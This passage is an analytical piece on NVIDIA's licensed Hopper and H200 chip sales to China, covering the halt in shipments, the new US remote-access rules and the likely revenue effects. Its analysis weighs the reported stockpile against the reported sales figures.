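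NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China for the quarter ending on 25 October. That figure may include chips other than the H200, yet it is far below the value of the reported stockpile of 600,000 H200s, which would be about $15 billion at Epoch AI's price of $25,000 each. NVIDIA may have recorded many of the sales in other quarters or not yet counted them as revenue, or the reported stockpile may be too large.

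On 17 November Kress said that NVIDIA was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. The 3.54-fold gap therefore reflects what American policy allowed after the H200 decision, but most Chinese companies never got as many chips as that policy would have permitted.

The day before, the United States had also acted to make it harder for Chinese companies to get around the controls by renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the new rules restrict the sale of chips to data centres that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, while The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) calls the restriction a ban.

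The investment bank Jefferies estimated these rules could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. Kress said they wouldn't affect total revenue, because NVIDIA already had more orders for products such as Vera Rubin than it could fill. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but her answer is consistent with the shortages at TSMC and the memory makers. If other customers are waiting for every accelerator NVIDIA can make, losing one group of buyers changes who gets the chips but has little effect on the world's total compute.
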